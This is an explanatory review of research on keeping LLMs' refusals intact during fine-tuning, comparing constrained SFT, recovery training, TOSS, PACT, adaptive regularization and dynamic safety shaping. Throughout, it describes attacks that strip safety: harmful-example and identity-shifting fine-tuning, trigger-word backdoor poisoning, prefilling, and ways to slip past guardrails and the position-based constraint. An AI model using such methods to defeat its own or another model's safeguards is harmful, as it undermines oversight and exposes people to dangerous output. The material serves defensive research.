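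Dropping the KL term to get the lower bound loosens the constraint. If the term had stayed in as a positive constant $c$, the weight on each token would have been $2/(1+r_t^{\beta_t}e^{c})$, which is below 1 from the first step. Dropping it is one reason training starts with no constraint. Keeping it was hardly possible, though, because computing it requires the optimal model, which nobody has.

The derivation motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee safety. The original objective penalises changes across the whole vocabulary, while the final loss contains only the training token. A high lower bound also doesn't show that the solution is close to optimal for the original objective. Experiments are needed to test whether the constraint preserves refusals.

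### What the method needs

Constrained SFT needs the aligned model's probability for every token in the training answers. These probabilities never change, so the software can compute them in one pass through the data before training and store one number per token. Training can then run without keeping a second model in memory. In timings by Qi and colleagues, constrained SFT took 5% to 7% longer than standard SFT: 910 seconds instead of 865 on Samsum, 443 instead of 416 on SQL Create Context, and 429 instead of 402 on GSM8K. DPO needs more computation because it processes two answers for each request.

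The method doesn't require safety examples or a judgement about which customers are malicious. Some other defences that act during fine-tuning mix safety data into the customer's dataset or alternate between training on each.

The constrained objective requires control of the training run, so it can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download. Even on a hosted service, the customer chooses the token at each position of the training answers, and from position 6 onwards the loss is close to the ordinary loss.

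## How much safety did the constraint preserve in its first tests, and at what cost?

Qi and colleagues tested constrained SFT on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, using three attacks from their 2023 work. The harmful-examples attack uses the 100 harmful requests and answers, and identity shifting uses the "obedient agent" data. The identity-shifting set originally had 10 examples, too few to fill a batch of 64, so they wrote more by hand to reach 100. Backdoor poisoning uses 200 examples. Half pair harmful requests with refusals, and the other half add the three nonsense words to harmful requests and give harmful answers.

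The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI as a percentage, averaged over three rounds.

| Attack | Llama-2 before | Standard SFT | Constrained SFT | Gemma before | Standard SFT | Constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Identity shifting | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 | 0 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Backdoor, words absent | 1.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Backdoor, words present | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 82.3 | 1.9 |

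These reductions are large, but some damage remains. Llama-2's 4.6% is about 15 of the 330 test requests, up from about 5 before the attack. Gemma's rate barely changed after two of the attacks, but identity shifting still raised it from 0% to 9.1%.

In the published version, Qi and colleagues added a comparison with Vaccine, a defence applied before the customer's data arrives to make the model harder to attack. With Vaccine, Llama-2's ASR was 87.3% after harmful examples, 78.2% after identity shifting and 90.0% after the triggered backdoor. Each rate is less than two points better than with no defence, so beating Vaccine is not much of an achievement. The paper also lists defences that act during fine-tuning, such as mixing in safety data or filtering the customer's examples, which would have been a more useful comparison.

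### The constraint and the warm-up

The main comparison changes both the constraint and the warm-up. The constrained runs used a ten-step warm-up, while the figures for standard SFT match the team's runs without one, although the example commands in Qi and colleagues' code turn warm-up on for both. A separate test on Llama-2 shows the effect of each change.

| Attack | Standard | Standard with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
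|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, words present | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |

The constraint accounts for most of the improvement on harmful examples and the backdoor, where warm-up does little by itself. Qi and colleagues conclude that this is true overall, but identity shifting is an exception. The constraint alone lowers its ASR by only ten percentage points and warm-up alone by 35, and the ASR becomes low only when the two are combined. When both runs use warm-up, adding the constraint lowers the ASR for identity shifting from 44.8% to 8.1%, a drop that is still large but about half the size of the headline figure.

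Warm-up preserved more safety than the constraint on both the identity-shifting data and the harmless Samsum data. Neither dataset contains harmful requests, so training on them can damage refusals only through shared weights. If much of that damage happens in the first few updates, warm-up would reduce it, but the constraint would take effect too late. The harmful examples, by contrast, directly train the model to comply with harmful requests at every step, so warm-up only delays the effect.

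### The cost on ordinary tasks

A defence that stopped the model from learning anything would also produce a low ASR. The team therefore trained both models on the three ordinary tasks, for three passes each. Scores for Samsum and SQL are ROUGE-1, and the GSM8K score is the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Llama-2 before | Standard SFT | Constrained SFT | Gemma before | Standard SFT | Constrained SFT |
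|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| SQL | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

Constrained SFT scored at most 1.6 points below standard SFT on summaries and database queries. The gap was larger for Llama-2 on GSM8K, a math benchmark, where standard SFT raised accuracy by 16.2 points and constrained SFT raised it by 11.9, about a quarter less. Qi and colleagues describe the results as "comparable utility", which seems generous for GSM8K.

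Standard SFT with warm-up scored 41.6 and constrained SFT without warm-up scored 37.2, so the loss comes from the constraint. Gemma had no such loss, and the paper doesn't explain why. Gemma's token probabilities may have moved less because its learning rate was lower, so the constraint would have had less to restrain. But Gemma also gained far more from the training, which makes that explanation less convincing.

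### Do the first five positions matter?

The team mainly argues that the strong constraint has to be at the start of the answer. To test this, they trained Llama-2 with the same $\beta$ at every position and compared the results with those from the usual setting, where $\beta$ is 0.5 at position 1, 2 at positions 2 to 5, and 0.1 after that. The first three result columns are ASRs, and the last three are task scores.

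| Setting | Harmful examples | Identity shifting | Backdoor, words present | Samsum | SQL | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 51.7 | 99.1 | 39.4 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 49.8 | 98.6 | 34.8 |
| 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 42.5 | 92.6 | 2.1 |
| Usual setting | 4.6% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 50.1 | 98.5 | 37.4 |

The most informative comparison is between 0.1 at every position and the usual setting, because they differ only at the first five positions. Tightening the constraint there reduced the ASR after fine-tuning on harmful examples from 86.2% to 4.6%. It also lowered the GSM8K score by two points and the Samsum score by less than two.

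The results for $\beta = 0.1$ at every token also fit the mathematics. A small $\beta$ keeps the loss close to the ordinary one, and these runs came out close to standard SFT with warm-up (86.2% against 89.4%, 41.6% against 44.8%, 74.4% against 80.5%).

A value of 2 everywhere gave the best safety but ruined the training. GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%, below the 25.5% the model scored before fine-tuning. A failure to learn can't explain this drop, because a model that had learned nothing would still have scored 25.5%. The paper offers no explanation, but the training may have disrupted the model's old way of answering without establishing a new one.

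The middle value, 0.5 everywhere, supports the argument less well. Its ASR after harmful examples was 7.2%, not much worse than with the usual setting. Both settings have 0.5 at position 1, so the constraint there may provide most of the protection against this attack, and the tight setting at positions 2 to 5 may matter mainly for the other two attacks. But 0.5 everywhere also constrains the positions after 5 more than the usual setting does, so the comparison can't separate the effect of loosening positions 2 to 5 from the effect of tightening the later ones.

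The experiment also lacks a control that puts the strong constraint on five later positions, say 21 to 25, and leaves the start loosely constrained. The results show that constraining the first five positions is enough to stop most of the attack, but not whether constraining five others would work too.

Even so, this is much better evidence than the curves of loss, gradient and KL divergence, which left open whether the early change was only a symptom. When the team held back learning at the early positions, most of the loss of safety didn't happen. The model still refused most harmful requests after training for 25 passes on the rest of every harmful answer, with nearly the full weight on each token.

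The mechanism is less clear. If the constrained model had learned to abandon its refusals, a protected opening would not have kept it safe. In tests by Leong and colleagues, models attacked without the constraint often abandoned a forced refusal. The low ASR suggests that constrained models mostly don't learn to do this, so the constraint probably limits a broader change in the model as well as the choice of the first words. This would make sense if the large gradients at the opening drive that broader change through the shared weights. A plot of the constrained model's KL divergence at each position, or a test with forced refusals, could have checked this, but the paper reports neither for the attacked models.

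### Training a model to turn back

Constrained SFT protects the model's shallow alignment without deepening it. The team's other proposal was to deepen the alignment before anyone fine-tunes the model. In their extreme example of the problem, safety training sets the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of everything after it at 1. The model looks perfectly safe because the probability of the whole answer is 0, but if someone supplies the first token, the model will complete the harmful answer.

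Recovery examples train the model for that situation. Each combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model is given the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and is trained to continue with the refusal. The resulting text reads strangely because "Step 1: Gather" is followed directly by "I cannot fulfill your request".

The full objective mixes these examples with harmless requests $x'$, paired with the original model's own answers $y'$:

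$$\min_\theta \; 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first term covers only the tokens of the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to produce the harmful opening. Half of the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise $k$ is a random number between 1 and 100. Llama-2-7B-Chat generated refusals to 256 harmful requests, and a jailbroken copy of it generated the harmful answers.

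Varying the longest opening used in training tests whether the model learns depth. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) when an attacker prefills 5, 40 or 160 harmful tokens, as Qi and colleagues report in the published version.

| Longest opening in training | 5 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
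| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

A model trained to return to refusing after harmful openings of up to 5 tokens did this well at 5 tokens but poorly at 40. Training on openings of up to 100 tokens protected the model even against openings of 160 tokens. Protection extended somewhat beyond the lengths used in training but depended mostly on them.

The same training helped against attacks that it didn't imitate. The success rate of GCG, the adversarial suffix attack, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI, and that of the attack that varies the sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. An attack that disguises requests as code still worked 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%. The model lost little usefulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on five other benchmarks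 changed by little more than a point.

The benefit depends partly on the training method. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports that adding harmful openings to the safety data made several alignment methods more robust to prefilling, but helped DPO less than methods based on supervised fine-tuning. The paper suggests this is because DPO is poor at making the preferred tokens, here the refusal, more probable.

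### Attacking the recovery-trained model

Recovery training alone left Llama-2 open to fine-tuning attacks, with an attack success rate (ASR) above 50% after fine-tuning on harmful examples or identity-shifting data. The table also covers the backdoor attack and the runs with the constraint. The "constrained" runs include the warm-up, which the "standard" runs lack.

| Attack | Original, standard | Recovery-trained, standard | Original, constrained | Recovery-trained, constrained |
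|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Backdoor, words present | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 12.7% |

Recovery training alone helped even less against the backdoor. The preprint described the recovery-trained model as having "better durability" against fine-tuning. The published version says "slightly better durability", which fits the results more closely.

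Unsurprisingly, deep alignment gives little protection against fine-tuning attacks. A prefilling attack leaves the weights as the recovery training set them, but a fine-tuning attack changes them, using answers that are harmful from the first token to the last. A deeply aligned model also assigns low probability to the later tokens of those answers, so the ordinary loss produces larger gradients there, which weaken the deeper alignment along with the shallow kind. The attack has more alignment to undo, but it also gets a training signal at every position where that alignment exists.

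Adding the constraint to the recovery-trained model made a large difference, but the results weren't consistently better than with the constraint on the original model. Recovery training made the method less dependent on warm-up for two of the attacks. Without warm-up, the constrained ASR after harmful examples was 9.4% for the recovery-trained model and 29.1% for the original, and after identity shifting it was 28.8% against 69.6%. The recovery-trained model did worse after the backdoor attack, at 16.4% against 9.7%.

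The recovery-trained model was also a compromise, because Meta's alignment data isn't public and the team had to add recovery examples to a finished chat model. They call this approach "inherently sub-optimal". A model given such examples throughout its safety training might resist fine-tuning better. In *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, a Princeton news article, O'Regan (2025) reports that Prateek Mittal, one of the paper's senior authors, considers deep alignment necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient.

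### Attacks that the tests left out

The attack sets were small. With 100 examples and a batch size of 64, 25 passes come to at most 50 gradient steps, whereas full training on Samsum took more than 600. The constraint slows harmful learning but doesn't reverse it, and the experiments don't show how long the protection would last in a longer attack. A provider can limit the number of passes, but at the same batch size, a customer with 10,000 harmful examples would get more steps from a single pass than these attacks got from all 25.

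None of the three attacks was designed to get around the defence, either. An attacker who knew the settings could begin every harmful answer with five tokens that the aligned model already expects, such as the start of a refusal, and start the harmful content at position 6, where the loss is almost the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods "may be subject to some future adaptive attacks".

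They also did not try prefilling on a model that had gone through constrained SFT. Such a model has trained on the later parts of harmful answers with little constraint, so it may readily continue one once somebody else has written the opening. Tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that this worry is reasonable. After constrained training on the harmless Samsum dataset, prefilling three tokens produced an ASR of 63.9%.

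All the safety figures come from a GPT-4 judge. A constrained model that opens with a hedge and then gives part of the harmful answer could score 4 and count as safe. The team also chose the values of $\beta$ themselves and compared settings on the same HEx-PHI requests as in the main results. But they used one setting for both models and all six datasets, which makes it less likely that the results come from careful tuning.

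The choice of models may matter more. Both have about 7 billion parameters. They nearly always refuse with the same few words, so the first five positions are an unusually good place to put a constraint. Constraining the same five positions might preserve less safety in a model that refuses in many different ways, or that writes a paragraph of reasoning before it refuses or complies.

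## Does it matter which tokens are protected, or only where they stand?

The settings of constrained SFT depend only on a token's position. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 choose what to protect by content instead. Most look for harmful material in the customer's training data and keep the model from learning it. The others find the words an aligned model uses to refuse and keep those words probable. If position is only a rough guide to content, both approaches should preserve more safety than constrained SFT for the same loss of learning.

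### Leaving out the first five tokens

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* starts with a simple defence based on position. The researchers fine-tuned a model as usual but left the first five tokens of every answer out of the loss. Those tokens stay in the text as context, so the model still learns to continue from them, but it is not trained to produce them.

The masked model was safer than the ordinarily trained one on HEx-PHI but worse on SlimOrca, the general instruction data it was supposed to learn. In many harmless examples, the first few tokens are most of the answer. One multiple-choice question in the data has the answer "D: advise people about safe driving in winter", and masking the first five tokens removes the letter.

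A mask is cruder than constrained SFT, so constrained SFT won't necessarily have the same drawback. The mask gives the first five tokens a weight of 0 throughout training. In constrained SFT, the weight starts at 1 and falls only as a token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model. If the aligned model gives each of four answer letters a probability of 0.25, constrained SFT can raise the correct one to near certainty with a weight that never drops below 0.67. With the mask, the model couldn't learn the letter directly.

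The researchers also object that a fixed mask misses harmful tokens that come later. Their fine-tuned model had moved towards an unsafe one at later tokens that included openly harmful words, such as "crime", but also innocent-looking ones.

### A score for every training token

Their alternative, called TOSS, uses two reference models, both trained from the aligned model. One learns from harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other from a small sample of good task data. Each token in the customer's training answers then gets the score

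$$S(y_t) = -\log \pi_{\text{task}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \log \pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token's score is its loss under the task model minus its loss under the unsafe model. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the unsafe model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.50 at the start of a harmful answer and the task model gives it 0.05. The score is $\ln 10 = 2.3$. A word to which both models give 0.6 scores 0. If the task model gives a digit in a calculation 0.9 and the unsafe model gives it 0.3, the digit scores −1.1.

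Adding and subtracting the loss under the aligned model shows what the score combines. With $\ell$ for the loss under each model,

$$S = (\ell_{\text{task}} - \ell_{\text{aligned}}) + (\ell_{\text{aligned}} - \ell_{\text{unsafe}})$$

A token scores high if harmful training made it easier to predict and task training didn't. When the researchers scored tokens with only the unsafe reference model, safety improved but the fine-tuned model learned the task less well, presumably because many useful tokens also occur in harmful text. Scoring with only the task reference model improved learning but not safety.

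TOSS ranks all tokens in the dataset together by this score and drops the top 10% from the loss, so a harmful answer can lose most of its tokens while a harmless one loses none. A version that dropped 10% of each answer did much worse on safety. The score doesn't depend on a token's position, although in some examples the dropped tokens include the opening ones.

A further version, TOSS-Pro, improves the unsafe reference model before the final scoring. It collects the training examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens, trains the unsafe model further on data that includes them, and scores the dataset again. The researchers ran two rounds of this process. Adding randomly chosen examples instead didn't help, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

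### How much the selection helped

The main test used 90,000 SlimOrca examples and 22,000 harmful ones. With 64 examples per batch and two passes over the data, training took about 3,500 gradient steps, far more than the 50 or fewer in the attacks Qi and colleagues used to test constrained SFT.

The main results are win rates, which measure how often GPT-4o prefers the tested model's answer to one from an ordinarily fine-tuned model. A win rate of 50% means no difference. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HEx-PHI, TOSS won 87.5% of comparisons and TOSS-Pro won 93.8%, while SEAL, an earlier method that drops whole examples, won 68.8%. TOSS also won 68.4% of comparisons on the SlimOrca test questions, so its better safety didn't come from learning less.

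An ordinarily trained model that complies with nearly everything is easy to beat, though. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, which the researchers measured by searching for refusal phrases, is less encouraging.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| Random 10% of tokens dropped | 82.7% | 87.3% |
| SEAL | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| TOSS | 54.5% | 58.8% |
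| TOSS-Pro | 43.6% | 59.1% |

These figures may exaggerate the harm. The TOSS model answered one request about lacing food with drugs with "Oh no, little one!" and a lecture on healthy food, and a phrase search could easily miss that this is a refusal. A judge model that scored harmfulness from 1 to 5 gave Llama-3 an average of 4.18 after ordinary training, 2.72 after TOSS and 2.09 after TOSS-Pro. But some failures are clear. When asked where to download a film illegally, the TOSS model recommended ten sites, while the TOSS-Pro model refused.

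The 10% limit on dropped tokens probably accounts for some of the remaining harm. About a fifth of the examples were harmful, so if harmful and harmless answers were equally long, roughly half of the harmful tokens would have stayed in the loss even if every dropped token had been harmful. Dropping more tokens made the model safer but eventually hurt its performance on the task.

The score also depends heavily on the unsafe reference model. On HEx-PHI with Llama-2, TOSS's win rate was 69% when that model was trained on 1,300 harmful examples, 56% with 1,000, and 44% with 500, which is worse than ordinary training. TOSS-Pro raised all three to about 74%. However, the unsafe model doesn't need to be trained on every kind of harm. In a test that added privacy-related harmful examples to the customer's data, TOSS lowered the HEx-PHI ASR from 87.6% to 53.0% with an unsafe model that had never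 trained on that category.

TOSS's safety advantage over SEAL almost disappeared on a dataset without openly harmful answers, which combined SlimOrca with "obedient agent" examples and other harmless examples known to weaken refusals. TOSS won 55.8% of the HEx-PHI comparisons, and SEAL won 55.6%. An unsafe model trained on harmful text provides little basis for identifying answers that do damage in other ways, such as by lacking the usual pleasantry.

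These results don't show that content is a better guide than position. The comparison methods drop random tokens or whole examples, or add safety data, and constrained SFT isn't among them. The first-five mask isn't a fair comparison either, because it drops a smaller share of tokens than TOSS in any dataset where answers average more than 50 tokens. A useful control would drop the same share as TOSS, all from the beginnings of answers.

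### Fifty words that make up a refusal

PACT, the method of Wang and colleagues, selects words from the vocabulary and leaves the customer's data as it is. To find its safety tokens, they had the aligned model answer harmful questions and then ran both the aligned and the base model along those answers. Each vocabulary item $v$ gets the average difference in probability:

$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

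The safety tokens are the 50 items with the highest values. Wang and colleagues repeat the search for each model because models refuse in different words.

The average gives position 200 the same weight as position 1, yet the top-ranked tokens look like pieces of refusal prefixes. For Gemma-2-9B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "fulfill", "your" and "request". For Llama-3.1-8B, they include "I", "can", "'t", "fulfill", "that" and "request", along with the marker that ends an answer, probably because refusals are short. Searching by content therefore largely turns up words from the start of refusals, as the theory of Lyu and colleagues would predict.

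As described earlier, promoting these tokens during generation made what appears to be the base Qwen model much safer. But the list includes "can" and "that", which also appear in many harmless sentences, so the challenge is to preserve these words without preventing the model from learning new tasks.

### Keeping the refusal words probable

PACT adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. At each position, it takes the aligned model's probabilities for the safety tokens, multiplies each by $d(v)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives a target $q_t$. With $p_t$ for the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the same tokens and $T$ for the number of answer positions, the training loss is

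$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda$ is 3 in the main experiments.

PACT's penalty fills a gap in constrained SFT, which can't restore a refusal word that is missing from the training answers. It covers the refusal word "I" at every position of every answer, whatever the customer wrote there. The target comes first in the KL divergence, so the penalty grows large when the fine-tuned model nearly rules out a word that the aligned model would have used.

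The penalty usually isn't zero even before training, when the two models are identical, because the target includes the weights $d(v)$ and the fine-tuned probabilities don't. Suppose the aligned model gives "I" and "can" equal probability, but "I" has three times the weight. The target shares are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the penalty pushes the model to favour "I" more than the aligned model did. Wang and colleagues deliberately left the weights out of the fine-tuned probabilities to amplify their effect.

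Their equations also don't specify whether the fine-tuned probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 within the list. If a list contains only "I" and "Sorry", and their probabilities fall from 0.90 and 0.09 to 0.10 and 0.01 while "Sure" rises to 0.89, the proportions within the list don't change. With rescaling, the penalty therefore stays the same even though the model has almost stopped refusing. Without rescaling, it rises by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. In practice, the listed words' raw scores at the first four positions of answers to harmful requests fell much less with this method than in ordinary training.

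### Asking the aligned model without the request

A shallowly aligned model gives refusal words little probability once a harmful answer has started, so a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model close to those probabilities provides very little protection after that point.

Wang and colleagues therefore run the aligned model a second time without the request, so that its only input is the answer so far. They mix the raw scores $z$ from the two runs:

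$$z_{\text{mix}} = (1-c_t)\,z_{\text{full}} + c_t\,z_{\text{no prompt}}$$

The mixture replaces the aligned model's ordinary scores in the calculation of $q_t$. To set $c_t$, they count how many safety tokens are needed to cover 90% of the probability within the list, and divide by the length of the list. A low share means that a few words dominate, which they take as a sign of a confident refusal. Then

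$$c_t = \sigma\left(I_{\text{fine-tuned}} - I_{\text{no prompt}}\right)$$

where $I$ is that share. If the fine-tuned model needs 10 of the 50 tokens and the aligned model without the request needs 2, $c_t$ is $\sigma(0.20 - 0.04)$, or 0.54.

The mixture is meant to rely mostly on the ordinary reference for harmless examples and on the reference without the request for harmful ones. It adapts less than the description suggests, because each share lies between 0.02 and 1. This keeps $c_t$ between 0.27 and 0.73, and close to a half when the shares differ only moderately.

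The method takes position into account only after this step. It keeps $c_t$ at full strength for the first $N$ positions, then lets it decay exponentially. This schedule changes which reference the penalty uses, but the penalty on safety tokens keeps the same coefficient throughout the answer.

It isn't obvious why leaving out the request should help. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as contamination by the harmful beginning of the answer, but that beginning is still there when the request is gone. Perhaps an aligned model is more likely to reject a harmful passage when no request precedes it. They cite earlier work that used the same idea against jailbreaks during text generation.

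### Which part of PACT does the work?

For the main tests, Wang and colleagues mixed 500 harmful examples with 4,500 from one of three ordinary tasks: mathematics (GSM8K), sorting news by topic (AGNEWS) and judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table gives the ASR on HarmBench, where the attacks were most successful overall, and the accuracy on the task.

| Model and task | ASR before | ASR, standard SFT | ASR, PACT | Accuracy, standard SFT | Accuracy, PACT |
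|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7.0% | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 7.0% | 95.0% | 20.5% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AGNEWS | 7.0% | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 9.5% | 87.0% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 16.0% | 77.0% | 4.0% | 46.4% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 0.0% | 86.0% | 14.5% | 75.7% | 79.8% |

PACT prevented most of the damage and lowered accuracy by at most three points. Qwen and Gemma still ended up less safe than the aligned models they started from, but both Llama models ended up safer. The push towards the strongest safety tokens may explain the Llama models' gain. If so, the models may also refuse more harmless requests, which these experiments didn't measure.

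An ablation on AGNEWS with Qwen2.5-7B starts with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary and adds PACT's components one at a time to show how much each contributes.

| Penalty | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 36.7% | 35.0% | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Safety tokens only | 25.9% | 28.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| + weights $d(v)$ | 18.9% | 23.5% | 51.5% | 89.2% |
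| + reference without the request | 6.7% | 5.5% | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| + decay with position | 5.8% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 89.1% |

The reference without the request matters most. It lowered the HarmBench ASR by 41 points, whereas restricting the penalty to 50 tokens lowered it by only 4. On StrongREJECT, the two changes lowered the score by 12 and 11 points. The decay with position raised accuracy by 0.4 points but made two of the three safety scores slightly worse.

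PACT is named for constraining a few chosen tokens, but it isn't clear that this is what makes it work. Wang and colleagues never tested a penalty over the whole vocabulary that used the reference without the request, and that version might have done nearly as well. The first comparison in the table is also hard to interpret, because penalties over 50 tokens and over the whole vocabulary can differ in strength even with the same $\lambda$.

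They also varied the length of the list. Results were best with 50 tokens and fairly stable up to 1,600. They take this as evidence that safety is concentrated in a few words. But tokens further down the list have smaller weights, so adding more than a thousand of them may barely change the penalty. Training with 50 randomly chosen tokens would have been a more informative test.

Comparisons with other defences also show that good protection is possible without a token list, though a list may help. With Llama-3.1-8B on AGNEWS, SafeGrad, which alters gradients instead of singling out tokens, had an ASR of 1.3% on StrongREJECT and 9.0% on HarmBench. PACT's rates were 2.6% and 1.0%, and the two methods' accuracies were within a point of each other. PACT took 1.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used 1.8 times the memory.

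A position-based method might handle harmful material badly when it follows a refusal. To test this, Wang and colleagues added persuasive jailbreak examples to the training data and put the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." in front of them. After ordinary training, the HarmBench ASR was 95.0%. With PACT it was 5.5%, compared with 1.5% when the sentence was absent. They didn't test constrained SFT, which might be vulnerable to the same trick.

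### Adjusting the constraint for each batch

A provider can also use one constraint for all tokens and positions and vary only how strongly it applies to different data. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, call this adaptive regularization. For each batch, they mix the ordinary loss with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the aligned one:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = 0.1 + 0.8\,s$$

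The risk score $s$ runs from 0 to 1. Here $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty, unlike the $\beta_t$ of constrained SFT. For a harmless batch, the ordinary loss has nine times the weight of the penalty, and for a harmful batch the ratio is reversed.

Goel and colleagues tried two ways of computing $s$. The first uses a separate language model to judge answers. The second adds almost no time to training and uses a simple classifier on the aligned model's internal state at the end of the request, before any answer exists. Harmful requests are easy to recognise from that state, with an AUROC above 0.9 (1 would be perfect separation and 0.5 chance).

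They fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples from HEx-PHI for 20 passes. Ordinary training raised all five models' attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI to about 97%. With adaptive regularization, the ASR ended between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to where each model had started. The regularization has no special setting for early tokens or refusal words.

But adapting the penalty made almost no difference in this test, because $\beta$ stays near its maximum when every batch is harmful. A fixed weight of 0.9 gave an ASR of 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% for the adaptive weight.

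This also helps explain why a whole-vocabulary KL penalty looked so weak in PACT's ablation. The penalty there had three times the weight of the ordinary loss, if the coefficient was the same as in the main experiments. In the fixed-weight runs of Goel and colleagues, it had nine times the weight. When they instead gave the ordinary loss nine times the weight of the penalty, the ASR was above 89%. This is only a likely explanation, because the models, data and tests all differ, but a penalty that ignores both position and content can evidently protect a model if it is strong enough.

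A penalty this strong would normally hold back useful learning too, which the risk score is meant to prevent. On Alpaca data with 1% harmful examples, ordinary training raised Qwen2.5-7B's ASR to 93.3%, while adaptive regularization kept it at 2.7%. The win rate on ordinary instructions was 78% with adaptive regularization and 79% with ordinary training. These are good results, but Goel and colleagues didn't run the fixed penalty on mixed data, so we can't tell whether the risk score is worth having.

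The method did less well when the training data looked harmless. After identity shifting, Qwen2.5-7B's ASR was 16.0% with the method and 22.8% with ordinary training. After training on GSM8K alone, Phi-3.5-mini's was 19.0% with the method and 29.0% with ordinary training. The Llama-3.1 model kept nearly all its safety in both cases. Even when the risk score is low, the penalty keeps one tenth of the weight, which may be enough to preserve safety in some models.

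It is also unclear how independent the safety judge was. Goel and colleagues name GPT-4 as the judge in one place and gpt-oss-20b in another, and gpt-oss-20b also computes the risk score in one version of their method. A model trained with that score may do well with that judge for reasons other than safety.

### When an answer changes halfway through

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) proposes dynamic safety shaping, a method that can separate the safe and unsafe parts of a single answer, which one risk score for a batch can't do. It uses a guardrail model, which is trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Providers normally run a guardrail on the finished answer and discard the example if the label is "unsafe".

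Attackers can get around this filter. The researchers' guardrail missed 3% of a set of harmful training answers, but it missed 34% after they added a harmless-sounding ending to every answer. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on whatever passed the guardrail. The model's safety score on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, was 79.2% after training with the original answers and 14.8% after training with the altered ones.

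Their solution is to show the guardrail the answer in growing pieces. After each chunk of text, they read off its raw scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" and compute

$$s_k = \sigma\left(z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

which estimates how safe the answer is up to the end of chunk $k$. Each token in that chunk then contributes

$$s_k\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + (1-s_k)\,\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

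to the loss. In a safe passage the model learns from the customer's text, and in an unsafe one the penalty keeps it near the aligned model. Smaller chunks follow changes in the text more closely but need more guardrail runs.

For answers that are harmful throughout, the score stayed near zero, so the constraint would be about equally strong at every position. With a safe-sounding opening added to the same answers, the score began high and fell as the text became harmful. The constraint would then be weak at the opening and strong afterwards, the reverse of constrained SFT's settings. This arrangement is better for an answer that begins like a refusal and then complies.

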